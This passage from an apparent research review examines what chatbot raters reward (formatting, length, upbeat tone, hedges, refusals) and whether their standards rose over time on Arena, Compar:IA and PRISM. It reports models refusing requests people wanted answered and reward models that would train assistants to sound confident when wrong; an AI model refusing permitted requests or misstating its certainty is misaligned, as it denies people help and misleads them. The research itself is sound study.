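- objects or ideas that do what only living things can do ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail")
- pairs of words that rarely occur together

All nine leading models used more inanimate subjects of this kind and more rare word combinations than human writers did. In conversation, most also used more strings of nouns and put related words further apart. The comparison is rough, because the human "conversations" were film and television subtitles, and the researchers did not test how easily people read the texts. But the small open models, apart from one trained to reason at length, were closer to the human essays on several measures. This is some evidence against roon's claim that the styles were never better, at least in ease of reading.

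Clark and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on mathematics and code, which rewards a model for a correct result whether or not a person could follow the explanation. If the training also favours short outputs, models may learn to squeeze more into each sentence. The researchers tested this on a small model by rewarding it for describing events correctly and penalising length. It learned to choose the shorter of two phrasings almost every time, for example by leaving out an optional "that", and it did the same in some constructions that this training had not covered.

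If Clark and colleagues are right, much of what annoys people in recent prose came from a kind of training that doesn't use raters, and the dislike isn't just a product of habit. They suggest that exposure may get readers used to some of these constructions, but they think others are inherently hard to follow. Developers can also reduce these features. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower on them than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

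### What each version predicts about ratings

Rising standards should make raters stricter with all answers. Wear-out should make them stricter only with answers in the worn-out style.

| What the rater judges | If standards rise | If the style wears out |
|---|---|---|
| One answer in the usual assistant style | More rejections | More rejections |
| One plain answer | More rejections | Little change |
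| Two answers in the usual style | More "both are bad" votes, about the same winners | More "both are bad" votes, about the same winners |
| An answer in the usual style and a plain one | About the same winners | The plain one wins more often |

The last row matters most for training. If boredom lowered the scores of the bulleted answers in the earlier example by a full point, they would win only 38% of the time instead of 62%, and a reward model fitted to the new votes would train the next assistant to use fewer bullets. A higher acceptance threshold would not have this effect.

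Arena's voters became more likely to reject both answers from the same unchanged models, while the stronger model kept winning about as often. Rising standards could explain this, but so could weariness with the similar style in which most models on the site write. Comparing how light and heavy users of assistants vote between an answer in that style and a plain one with the same content would help separate the explanations. Averaging all the votes could hide the weariness, because new users may still be coming to like the style while experienced users are tiring of it, and their votes would cancel out.

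## The view that raters reward the conventions because they help

Raters may choose answers with headings, lists and careful hedges simply because these help people get what they asked for. If so, the conventions spread because raters kept noticing that they worked, and neither a liking for familiar styles nor boredom with them explains much.

### What each convention can do for a reader

Lists and headings help people who don't read every word. The cook in the rice example can skip to the line about reheating, and someone comparing four phones can scan the prices. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 103 studies of teaching materials, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, highlighted words and visual pointers helped people remember material and apply it to new problems. Participants also reported less mental effort, and the benefit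 did not detectably depend on how much they already knew about the subject. Headings that help students find the main point probably help other readers too, although none of these participants were choosing between two chatbots.

A longer answer can be more complete. A person asking about frozen rice may not know to ask how fast the rice should cool, and a longer answer is more likely to include that detail. A hedge can show the reader which claim to check before acting on it. A refusal that gives a reason lets the asker judge whether rewording the request would help. An upbeat tone is harder to defend as useful, although a nervous beginner may be more willing to ask a friendly assistant a second question.

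Experience also supports this view. Someone who has followed hundreds of chatbot answers has seen how they turned out, and may prefer numbered steps because they have worked better for tasks like fixing a printer. That preference comes from exposure but is also a judgment about what works.

This view is hard to tell apart from the familiarity view, since both predict that regular users will favour the conventions. But if raters reward usefulness, their preferences should depend on the task, so they should favour lists for instructions and mark them down in love letters. They should also turn against a convention that gets in their way, however often they see it. If raters reward familiarity, they should rate every convention they see daily somewhat higher, including hedges and refusals.

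### How style control works

Checking these predictions requires knowing what voters reward, and raw win rates are a poor guide. A strong model that writes long answers will win often, which makes length look popular even if voters don't care about it. Style control is a statistical adjustment for this problem. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied it to Arena's ranking in August 2024 in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, partly to find out why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high.

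The method extends the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a vote depends only on the difference between two scores. Style control gives each model a score and adds a second difference, in style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma (s_A - s_B)]}}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' scores, $s_A$ and $s_B$ measure some feature of the two answers, such as the number of bold phrases, and $\gamma$ is the reward for that feature. Logistic regression finds the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that best fit all the votes at once. With several features, each has its own $\gamma$.

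The regression can separate the effect of the model from the effect of its style because models don't write the same way every time. Suppose model A usually uses more bullets than model B and wins 62% of their contests. If A also wins 62% of the contests in which both answers have the same number of bullets, the regression will give A the higher score and give no credit to bullets. If A wins only half of those contests, the regression will score the models equally and attribute A's advantage to bullets.

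Li and colleagues measured the difference in length between two answers by dividing the gap in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, by the answers' combined length. They did this because 20 extra tokens hardly matter between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the measure gives 0.02, but matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40, where it gives 0.33. After they controlled for length, headings, bold text and lists, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Of these features, raters rewarded length by far the most.

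They acknowledged a limitation of the adjustment. A model may answer a reasoning question better when it explains each step, which also makes the answer longer. The regression would then attribute some of the reward for good reasoning to length.

### Bold text, lists and length

Compar:IA is a French government site that works much like Arena. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models there, counting only the text on screen at the moment of each vote. They report how much an answer's odds of winning rise when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. One standard deviation is a typical gap between two answers, and a 19% rise in the odds would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 54%.

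| Feature | Measured alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (may be chance) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (may be chance) | +2.4% |

Most of the rewards shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. An answer with headings usually has bold text and lists as well, so in a regression that includes only lists, the estimated reward for lists also reflects whatever voters liked about the other features. The last column uses the 127,092 votes with every measurement available. On those votes the reward for bold falls from 20.4% to 11.0%, so nearly half of it overlapped with length and wording. The reward for lists becomes too small to distinguish from zero, which counts against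 the view that raters have acquired a taste for bullets as such.

These effects are modest. A half-point bonus for bullets, as in the earlier example, would raise the odds by 65%. But training can enlarge a small bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added pairs to a preference dataset. In each pair, the winner contained a list and the loser was the same answer without it. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for the version with a list rose from 51% to 77.5%.

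Length raised an answer's odds of winning on Compar:IA by 8.3% overall, but the effect was much larger when the answers being compared were short. In those comparisons, a standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6%, compared with 6.3% in comparisons of longer answers. We would expect this if raters want completeness, because short answers often leave out something that matters and long ones seldom do.

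A varied vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50, raised an answer's odds of winning by 16.8%, more than any formatting feature in the full regression. Technical terms and names can raise this share, so voters may be rewarding specific answers, but the increase was still 13.3% when the researchers ignored capitalised words. Regular users dislike repetitive phrasing in assistants' prose, so voters who only wanted more of what they were used to would have little reason to favour variety.

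The effect of formatting also depended on the task. Bold text raised the odds by 39% when people asked for advice and 35% when they asked for a summary, but it may have hurt translations, where it has no obvious purpose. Code blocks helped in programming tasks but hurt in writing tasks. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword, which is crude, but *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found a similar pattern in Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. Formatting helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance, while tables did little for writing tasks and sometimes lost votes there.

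This fits the usefulness view, though people can also have task-specific habits, such as expecting bullets in advice and none in a poem. Two other findings fit it less well. On Compar:IA, raters rewarded bold text more on politics (+64%) than on cooking (+24%), where it would seem more useful, although the estimates for single subjects are rough. Caoui also found that tastes in formatting and tone varied more between people than between prompts, while the value people placed on a capable model varied more between prompts. If a layout helped everyone with the same task, tastes in formatting should vary more by task than by person.

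Bold text also mattered much less in longer conversations. In the regression with formatting alone, it raised the odds by 30% in votes after a single exchange but by only 7% after two or more. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visual cues are most useful to voters who have little other evidence. Voters who have seen two models answer a follow-up question have better evidence than bold type. A less favorable explanation is that bold text sways first impressions and adds little once people know the models better. People also chose whether to continue a conversation, so those who voted later may have been different people with different questions.

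Arena and Compar:IA attract people who want to compare models. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a ranking built from more ordinary use. People chat with a model of their choice in Scale's application, which occasionally shows them two answers, one from that model and one from another. About 60% of participants had made three comparisons or fewer. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favored richer formatting.

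Longer loading times also raised ratings, which is strange because a delay doesn't help the user. Scale AI guesses that people take the wait as a sign of careful thought, in which case they were rewarding something that only looks like quality. Caoui, by contrast, found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did worse on Arena than their test scores would predict, and attributes this to their slowness. But the Arena data don't include response times, so the disagreement remains open.

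Findeis and colleagues had an AI model decide which of two answers showed more of a trait, such as confidence, instead of counting symbols. They then checked how often human voters had picked that answer. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. In 10,000 English-language conversations from Arena in mid-2024, it was 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for wordiness and 0.11 for factual correctness. Answers that ended with a follow-up question did slightly worse than others (−0.03), although chatbot users are very familiar with offers such as "Would you like some ideas for using up frozen rice?"

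They also compared experts and non-experts who had judged the same pairs of answers. Both groups favoured wordier answers, but non-experts did so more strongly, scoring 0.37 in both sets of judgments, while experts scored 0.30 and 0.32. Non-experts may need more explanation. They may also find the content harder to judge, and so rely on the length of the answer.

### Upbeat tone

In April 2025 Arena extended style control to tone and emoji. An AI model labelled the tone of each chatbot's side of a conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some people send prompts like "Roast me", to which a harsh reply is a good answer.

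When the regression included tone and emoji, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The experimental Maverick, the version on Arena, was a different model from the one Meta released publicly under nearly the same name. Findeis and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts and found the Arena version more enthusiastic and wordier in almost every pair. Whether or not Meta intended it, the Arena version was well suited to what voters on the site rewarded.

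It is doubtful whether cheerfulness helped those voters. In the month-long trial, the warm chatbots seemed no more helpful than the cold ones, and they lost most of their lead in how engaging people found them. An Arena voter usually judges a single exchange, which resembles the first day of that trial more than the last. The reward for tone could therefore reflect real pleasure that would fade with repeated use. The evidence that voters reward emoji is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that human voters in an earlier Arena dataset favoured bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, but not emoji. The small reward for emoji on Compar:IA could reflect a change in taste since then, or a different site and language.

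### What people say they want and what they reward

If people could explain accurately why they liked an answer, we could ask them whether the conventions help. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested how well this works, using 29,347 answers that 1,396 PRISM participants had rated in late 2023. Before chatting, the participants scored the importance of seven qualities, such as factual accuracy, safety and creativity. They then wrote a prompt, read answers to it from up to four models and rated each answer from 1 to 100.

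The researchers measured each quality with a proxy that a computer could count. For factual accuracy, they counted figures and capitalised words per hundred words, and for safety, they counted cautionary phrases. They also measured features the survey had not mentioned, including length, lists, headings and refusal language. They then compared answers to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote each one.

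Length mattered more than anything else they measured. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, about a tenth of the usual gap between a participant's best and worst answers. Lists and headings raised scores by 1.9 points, and refusal language lowered them by 2.1. The model and the position of the answer on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings. This rose to 22.6% with the seven stand-ins added, 23.1% with the features nobody had asked about added instead, and 25.6% with both.

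People may still care more about accuracy than about length, because the stand-ins for accuracy were crude. The number of figures and names in an answer had almost no relation to how factual participants thought it was. They thought longer answers were more factual, though, either because they treated length as a sign of accuracy or because longer answers contained more facts. Their stated reasons for choosing an answer didn't settle this. Participants who said they chose an answer for its accuracy usually also thought it was accurate, but the stated reasons had little relation to features the researchers could measure, such as length.

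Some details favour the usefulness view. Later in each conversation, participants compared two answers from the same model, and the longer one still tended to score higher, by 1.8 points. Better models writing longer answers therefore cannot fully explain the reward for length. That reward was also larger when people had written longer prompts, which may need fuller answers. Half the answers had 57 words or fewer, and at that length another sentence often adds something.

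In written comments, at least 24% of participants asked at some point for longer or more detailed answers, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. The real shares were probably higher, because the researchers' automatic method missed most such requests. People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations. Participants seem to have known what they wanted when they saw a particular answer, although their stated general priorities did not predict how much they would reward length. Experience with language models made no detectable difference to how well participants' stated priorities matched their ratings.

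### Hedges

Arena's voters tend to favour answers without hedges. On the familiarity view, such answers should look careless, because regular users see hedges all the time. Caoui had an AI model sort answers into assertive, neutral and tentative, where tentative answers contained phrases like "This might help" or "I don't know". Tentative answers, about 15% of the total, lost votes in every kind of task. Caoui estimates that a tentative answer would win about 45% of the time against an otherwise identical neutral one. Findeis and colleagues also found that voters favoured the more confident answer of a pair and disfavoured the one that admitted more uncertainty.

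A model may hedge because it lacks the information to answer well, so some of the hedged answers were probably worse in other ways too. Stock cautions, such as advice to consult a professional, are less likely to depend on whether the model has that information. In PRISM, they made almost no difference to ratings, adding 0.05 points out of 100.

Reward models can inherit raters' dislike of doubt. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), a reward model should rank a correct answer first, then a correct answer that expresses doubt, then a wrong answer that expresses doubt, and last a wrong answer stated flatly. The paper reports that reward models trained on preferences are commonly biased against uncertainty, and that they can score the flat wrong answer above the doubtful one. An assistant trained on such scores would learn to sound sure when it is wrong.

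Yet a well-placed hedge is useful. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the answers they knew were wrong. People accepted 34% of those answers, compared with 59% without hedges, and accepted correct answers at about the same rate as before. When the system chose where to hedge, only 69% of its hedges were on wrong answers. People accepted 49% of the correct answers it hedged by mistake, down from 87%, and slightly more of the wrong answers it left unhedged. The differences in this second test were not statistically reliable, but they suggest that bad hedging could cancel out the benefit.

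An Arena voter immediately sees the drawback of a hedge, which is a less definite answer. The benefit comes later, if at all, when the voter avoids acting on a mistake, so a vote cast after half a minute of reading can't reflect it. Hedges may therefore help people more than their votes reflect. This is also a problem for the usefulness view, which assumes that raters are good judges of what helps them.

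### Refusals

Refusals lose votes even more predictably, as Findeis and colleagues found on Arena and Chen and colleagues found in PRISM. This is weak evidence about habit, because a refusal usually competes with an answer that does what the person asked, and nobody claims that familiarity would make people prefer the refusal. The familiarity view predicts that people will prefer the usual kind of refusal to an unusual one, so testing it requires comparing different ways of refusing.

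Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, made such a comparison with 480 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant read questions together with an innocent or harmful motive for asking them, and then rated one of five kinds of response:

- a flat refusal ("I can't answer that")
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal that offered something related
- partial compliance, which gives general information, leaves out the usable details and never mentions a refusal
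- a full answer

People liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was harmful. Partial compliance came second and cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusal. The motive made very little difference.

Zheng and colleagues then found that nine leading models mostly refused requests of this kind, with or without a reason, and rarely used partial compliance. Six reward models also undervalued partial compliance. So people preferred the response they were least likely to have seen from an assistant. The reward models may favor plain refusals partly because of the written instructions given to annotators.

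More recent refusals seem no closer to what people like. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises earlier user studies in which people generally preferred refusals that gave explanations and alternatives. But in tests for *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 90% of models' refusals were explicit, none contained a hedge, and only 3% opened with an explanation. About half the models hardly ever apologised, so the apologetic refusal that many users remember may be becoming less common. Models tended instead to criticise the request.

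This is weaker evidence against familiarity as a general explanation than it seems. Most people rarely make requests that an assistant refuses, so they may not have seen enough refusals to grow used to any form. Partial compliance also looks like an ordinary answer, and in that sense it is the most familiar of the four responses that withhold something. Its popularity doesn't prove that it serves people well, since some participants may have liked it because they didn't notice that anything was missing.

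### Why the votes can't settle it

Familiarity alone can't explain why voters reward bold text and length, ignore stock cautions, and mark down admissions of doubt and closing questions, because regular users encounter all of these. It could still explain part of the reward for the conventions that voters favor, but a regression on votes can't measure how large that part is. One person might pick the bulleted answer about rice because they found the cooling step faster, and another because the plain answer looked unfinished. Both cast the same vote, so $\gamma$ is the same whichever of them is typical.

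If the reward for formatting were only a bias, removing it should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability that don't involve voters. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven such tests, and the adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with every one. On the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. All the differences were small enough to be due to chance. These tests also don't measure how easily a person can read and use an answer, so a ranking could match them closely and still be wrong about whether headings help.

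The same researchers call for experiments that change the formatting but keep the content fixed. These would show how much of the reward is for bold text itself and how much is for the better or fuller answers it tends to appear in. They would not by themselves show whether people choose bold text because it helps them read or because they expect to see it.

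## Whether the same answers are judged differently as chatbot use grows

Finding out whether habit has changed raters' standards requires comparing votes from different periods while the assistants stay the same, which they rarely do. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently on several tasks in June 2023 than it had in March, under the same name. Their own study, which uses votes on Arena, is the largest to get around this problem.

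### Votes on models that did not change

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, published a log of Arena votes in August 2024. Some models on the site were frozen, meaning their version never changed. These were either dated versions that a company promises not to change, such as gpt-4-0613, or open models whose files anyone can download. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 models whose names could refer to a changing product, leaving 106 frozen models and 1,260,967 votes on pairs of them, cast between 1 May 2023 and 14 August 2024.

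"Both are bad" votes made up 19.4% of all votes on the site in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over that time the models improved substantially, and one from August 2024 would on average score about 78% against one from May 2023. Voters with constant standards should therefore have rejected far fewer answers by the end, so the share of these votes is not enough on its own to show whether standards changed.

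Chen and colleagues therefore compared each pair of models only with itself. To see why, suppose a site has one pair of weak models, which it retires after March, and one pair of strong models, which it adds in March. Each pair gets the same number of votes.

| Share of "both are bad" votes | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pair | 20% | 24% | retired |
| Strong pair | not yet added | 10% | 14% |
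| All votes | 20% | 17% | 14% |

Voters became harsher towards both pairs, by 2 points a month, yet the overall share fell because better models arrived. The regression that Chen and colleagues used separates the two changes:

$$P(\text{both are bad}) = a_p + b\,t$$

Here $t$ is the number of months since May 2023, $a_p$ is a starting level that differs for each pair $p$, and $b$ is the monthly change shared by all pairs. A weak pair gets a high $a_p$, so the arrival and retirement of models can't affect $b$. In the example, $b$ is 2 points.

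On Arena, $b$ was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), against an average rejection rate of 17.1%, so the rise is very unlikely to be chance. By August 2024 voters were about 18 points more likely to reject both answers from a given pair than they had been in May 2023, though that total combines many pairs that were each on the site for only part of the period. Without the regression, the rise still appears in the fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for all fourteen, and the average rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

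Rejections rose by 1.91 points a month in 2024, replacing votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed the same. Among votes that picked a winner over the same months, the stronger model's share stayed at about two-thirds. A rising acceptance threshold would usually produce this pattern.

The evidence that relative verdicts held steady is weaker for 2023. In the first months the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points, and from December it stayed 4 to 6 points below its starting level. Few people were voting then, and they were judging a small set of early models. Because 92% of the votes come from 2024, the finding that relative verdicts held steady applies mostly to seven and a half months of that year.

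Research on computer-made speech shows a similar split between stable rankings and shifting scores. At regular contests, listeners score artificial voices from 1 to 5. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, collected 187 voices, most from contests held between 2008 and 2020, and played them to 304 new listeners. The voices from each contest kept nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.98, but their scores typically moved by between a quarter and three-quarters of a point.

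The new listeners heard voices from all the contests together, so the scores may have changed because of the other voices in the test rather than the passage of time. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) tested this by replaying some of the voices in tests that included only good ones. The weakest voices in these tests lost the most, and one dropped by 1.28 points. So people's absolute ratings of the same thing can fall when they hear better examples, as Helson's theory predicts.

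### Prompts, servers and page design

Even a frozen model's answers varied between votes, because each Arena voter wrote a new prompt and the models wrote new replies. The log omits the text of both and includes only details such as length, language and labels for the prompt's difficulty. The rise could therefore come from something other than the voters' standards. Chen and colleagues looked for such causes by adding adjustments to the regression or limiting it to certain votes.

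| Votes or adjustments | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, type, difficulty and length, and for follow-up messages | 1.57 |
| Only easy, single-message prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.41 |
| Only open models | 2.12 |
| Only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
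| Only dated models whose answers kept a stable length | 0.97 |
| Only changes between major edits to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Only changes between any two edits to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Without the last week, when traffic surged | 1.56 |

The rise appears in all 28 versions of the analysis they list, and in 27 it is too large to put down to chance. The exception is important because it includes only prompts marked in the log as recurring often, so it comes closest to asking the same questions twice. Its estimate is 1.61 points a month, but this is so uncertain that the true figure could be zero.

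The labels record how difficult a prompt was, but not whether it was the kind of question that models tend to get wrong. Experienced users may learn to ask more such questions. Chen and colleagues calculated that, to explain the whole rise, the unrecorded features of prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones under a standard assumption, and about three times as much under a more cautious one. This is only partly reassuring, because the recorded features explain about 2% of the variation in votes and may be a poor guide to how much the unrecorded ones matter.

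A company can also change how it runs a frozen model, for example by giving it new hidden instructions or a lower length limit. This would often change how much the model writes, so Chen and colleagues checked the length of the answers. Only 8 of the 40 models had a stable length. The others may have drifted because people asked them different things or because the companies changed something. Since the rise is smallest among the stable models, part of the main figure could come from changes in how companies ran the models. The stable models also cover different months from the rest, which could also explain their smaller rise.

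Answer length would not reveal a change in how the text reaches the screen. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found in *Worth the Wait?*, a later study of Compar:IA, that this can matter a great deal. From March 2026, when a visitor opened with a prompt that a model had already answered, the site randomly either showed a new answer as the model wrote it or displayed the stored answer all at once. Visitors saw 265 texts both ways. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called the instant version less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect.

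Such an effect could explain the rise on Arena only if delivery had become steadily worse for many companies' models at the same time. Slower delivery alone would probably not be enough, since answers that took longer to appear did about as well as others on Compar:IA. The finding shows that people can judge the same words differently for reasons unrelated to the words or to their own standards.

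The remaining possible cause is Arena's own page. Arena's programmers changed the voting page's code 56 times during the period, and 11 of the changes were large. The rejection rate shifted by an average of 1.6 points around the large changes, more often down than up, and it shifted about as much around 36 other dates that Chen and colleagues chose for comparison. The rejection rate also kept rising between changes. A new button or layout is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

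### The same voters and the newcomers

Ratings of a product often fall over time because its keenest buyers come first. Votes on Arena could have become harsher for the same reason if enthusiasts tried it in 2023 and sceptics arrived in 2024, even if no one's standards changed.

Chen and colleagues tested this by following individual voters. The log has no names, but each vote has a code based on the internet address it came from. For 24,508 of these codes, the votes spanned at least a month. The regression gave each code, like each pair of models, its own starting level, so it compared voters only with themselves. These voters' rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. A stricter version compared votes cast more than a month apart from the same address on the same pair of models. In that version, rejections rose by 2.30 points a month, though it used only 11,642 votes.

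Some of this rise could come from practice at voting on Arena. In any given month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than those who had voted less. But adjusting for the number of earlier votes reduced the rise for the same address by only about a fifth, to 1.50 points a month.

People who started voting later were also harsher from their first vote. Chen and colleagues looked at the first recorded vote from each address and found that voters were 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers from the same pair for each month later they started. Those who first voted in August 2024 were nearly 12 points more likely to do so than those who first voted in May 2023. This fits Helson's theory, but people who arrive later may also differ in other ways, such as how much they know about AI or how sceptical they are of it.

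Internet addresses identify voters imperfectly. Several people in an office may share one, and someone whose home internet address changes will look like a newcomer. Some of the "first" votes in 2024 probably came from people who had been voting for a year. This weakens the evidence about newcomers more than the evidence about harsher voting in general, since a returning voter with a new address is still a voter who has become stricter.

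Arena chooses the models, so the quality of the last pair a voter saw is partly random, and it made almost no difference to how harshly they judged the next one. When the researchers compared voters only with themselves, verdicts were slightly milder after a strong model. If better answers do raise people's standards, they seem to do so slowly, as Chen and colleagues expected.

### A drift that the models shared

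If the voters had changed, rejections should have risen for all the frozen models together. Chen and colleagues tested this with the 18 models that had at least 10,000 votes over four months or more. Rejections rose significantly for 17 of them, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. A company watching any one of those 17 might have concluded that its model was getting worse.

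For each model, the researchers then estimated how much rejections had changed each month on pairs that did not include it, and subtracted that change from the model's own figures. If the other pairs had 5 points more rejections in June than at the start, for example, they would subtract 5 points from the model's June figure. This correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall.

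The correction for each model used no votes on that model, so it couldn't remove a decline that affected only that model. This makes it unlikely that 17 models each got worse independently. But a general change in the prompts or the site would also affect every model at once, so the result doesn't show that the voters themselves changed.

### Higher standards without a cause

Chen and colleagues have made a good case that people on Arena became harder to please, but they could not determine why. The log doesn't record how much anyone used chatbots. The average quality of the models on the site rose almost linearly with time (a correlation of 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily in those months, such as public discussion of chatbots' mistakes, would fit the votes equally well. It is also impossible to tell from the votes whether people raised their threshold for a good answer or examined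 answers more closely.

Voters became less tolerant of the usual kind of chatbot answer during these months, even though they were reading more and more of them. If repeated contact had been the main influence, they should have become more tolerant. But voters could have grown fonder of headings and bullets while also getting stricter about facts, and the stricter standard might hide the fondness in the overall results.

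The steady ranking doesn't rule out a change in taste either. If voters came to prefer plainer answers, this would help the stronger model in pairs where it writes more plainly and hurt it where it doesn't. The two effects could cancel out in the average. Chen and colleagues found that voters' standards rose, but the log contains no text, so they could not check whether models with more formatting gained or lost.

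The votes also end in August 2024, before much of the growth in daily use. If rejections had kept rising by 1.71 percentage points a month for another two years, the rejection rate for a typical frozen pair would have gone from 17% to about 58%. That is conceivable for voters used to 2026 models judging one from 2023, but it is just as possible that standards levelled off. Chen and colleagues leave this open.

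### A counselling chatbot before and after ChatGPT

University of Toronto researchers ran the same chatbot experiment before and after ChatGPT's release, as reported in *The Impact of ChatGPT Exposure on User Interactions* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2025). Their chatbot, MIBot, encourages smokers to think about quitting. It asks scripted questions, such as what the person likes least about smoking, and a language model writes a short reflection on each reply. On 18 November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT's release, 143 smokers recruited through Prolific talked to MIBot. On 16 May 2023, 129 different smokers talked to the same version.

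The second group was less satisfied. On a scale from 0 to 1, average satisfaction was 0.74 before ChatGPT and 0.66 after it, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance (P = 0.001). The score combined three things:

- a standard questionnaire about how empathetic the conversation felt
- how positive people were when they described the chatbot in three words
- whether they suggested a change to it

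Of the three parts, only empathy fell significantly, from 0.77 to 0.72. The averages Zhu and colleagues report for the parts don't combine to give the overall scores, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the fall in them. The two groups wrote replies of about the same length, and MIBot had about the same effect on both groups' confidence that they could quit.

By May 2023, 64% of the second group had used ChatGPT, and only 9% had never heard of it. If ChatGPT had made people harder to please, its heaviest users should have been the least satisfied with MIBot. Zhu and colleagues scored each person's familiarity with ChatGPT from 0 to 126, based on how long they had used it, how often, and for how long at a time. People with higher scores were slightly less satisfied, but the correlation was weak (−0.17) and the researchers did not consider it significant.

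An earlier draft, *Does Exposure to ChatGPT Change How Users Interact with a Motivational-Interviewing Chatbot?* (2024), reported that people who knew ChatGPT better were clearly less satisfied. It used regressions that predicted a person's familiarity with ChatGPT from their satisfaction and other measures. The published version replaced these with separate correlations, and the link became too weak to rely on. With only 129 people, this result could reflect either a real but modest effect or no effect.

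This leaves a difference between two groups of people, six months apart. The second group was on average three and a half years older, and fewer of them had recently tried to quit smoking (36% against 48%). Either difference might affect how someone feels about a chatbot that asks them about smoking. Zhu and colleagues suggest that expectations of chatbots may have risen generally, even among people who had not used ChatGPT much. The newcomers on Arena seem to show the same thing, but no one measured what people in either case had read or heard about chatbots.

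People who knew ChatGPT better were more likely to suggest a change to MIBot (a correlation of 0.19), which connects individual experience with a higher standard. It is easier to notice that something is missing after using a chatbot that has it. They also reported a larger increase in how important quitting smoking was to them, so their criticism didn't mean that MIBot had failed them.

The experiment can't separate a higher standard from a habit very well, because MIBot doesn't behave like ChatGPT. It asks scripted questions in a fixed order and says little. Someone used to ChatGPT might give it a lower satisfaction score because they now know how good a chatbot can be, which would be a higher standard, or because they expect a chatbot to give long, fluent answers, which would be a habit.

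### What people said they wanted, two years apart

In late 2023, PRISM's 1,500 participants were asked to describe, in a few sentences, how an AI model should always behave. Kirk and colleagues followed up with 530 of them in September 2025, by which time they had become much heavier chatbot users.

| Among the 530 who returned | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used language models daily | 5.3% | 32.3% |
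| Had never used one | 19.4% | 2.1% |
| Called themselves "very familiar" with them | 25.3% | 49.4% |

About three-quarters used the models more often than before, and only 4% used them less. If heavy use changes what people want from an assistant, the change should show in this group. Kirk and colleagues showed each person their statement from 2023 and asked whether it still represented their preferences. Of the 530 people, 488 (92.0%) agreed or strongly agreed that it did.

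They then invited people to edit the statement until it reflected their current preferences, and 248 (46.8%) changed something. At least 206 people (39%) must have agreed that their statement still stood and then edited it, even if everyone who had not agreed also made an edit. Most edits were small, averaging about 120 characters, and some only corrected spelling or wording. Others softened a rule or added a new one about accuracy or tone.

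Kirk and colleagues also used an AI model to pick out the topics in everyone's statements and sorted the topics into 20 themes, such as honesty, politeness, impartiality and the citing of sources. Only the wish for guidance suited to the individual became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of people to 49.8%. The themes included writing style and clear explanation, but none was about headings, bold type or lists. People either had no firm views on these conventions or did not think of them as something to instruct an AI about.

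This is decent evidence that two years of heavier use did not change people's broad principles, but much weaker evidence about their standards for a particular answer. Suppose someone wrote in 2023 that an assistant should be "clear and concise", and thought the plain answer about freezing rice was a perfect example. By 2025 they might find that answer bare and prefer the version with headings, because they now expect a clear answer to look like that. They would still sincerely agree with what they wrote. Similarly, a reader used to 400-word answers may consider 200 words concise.

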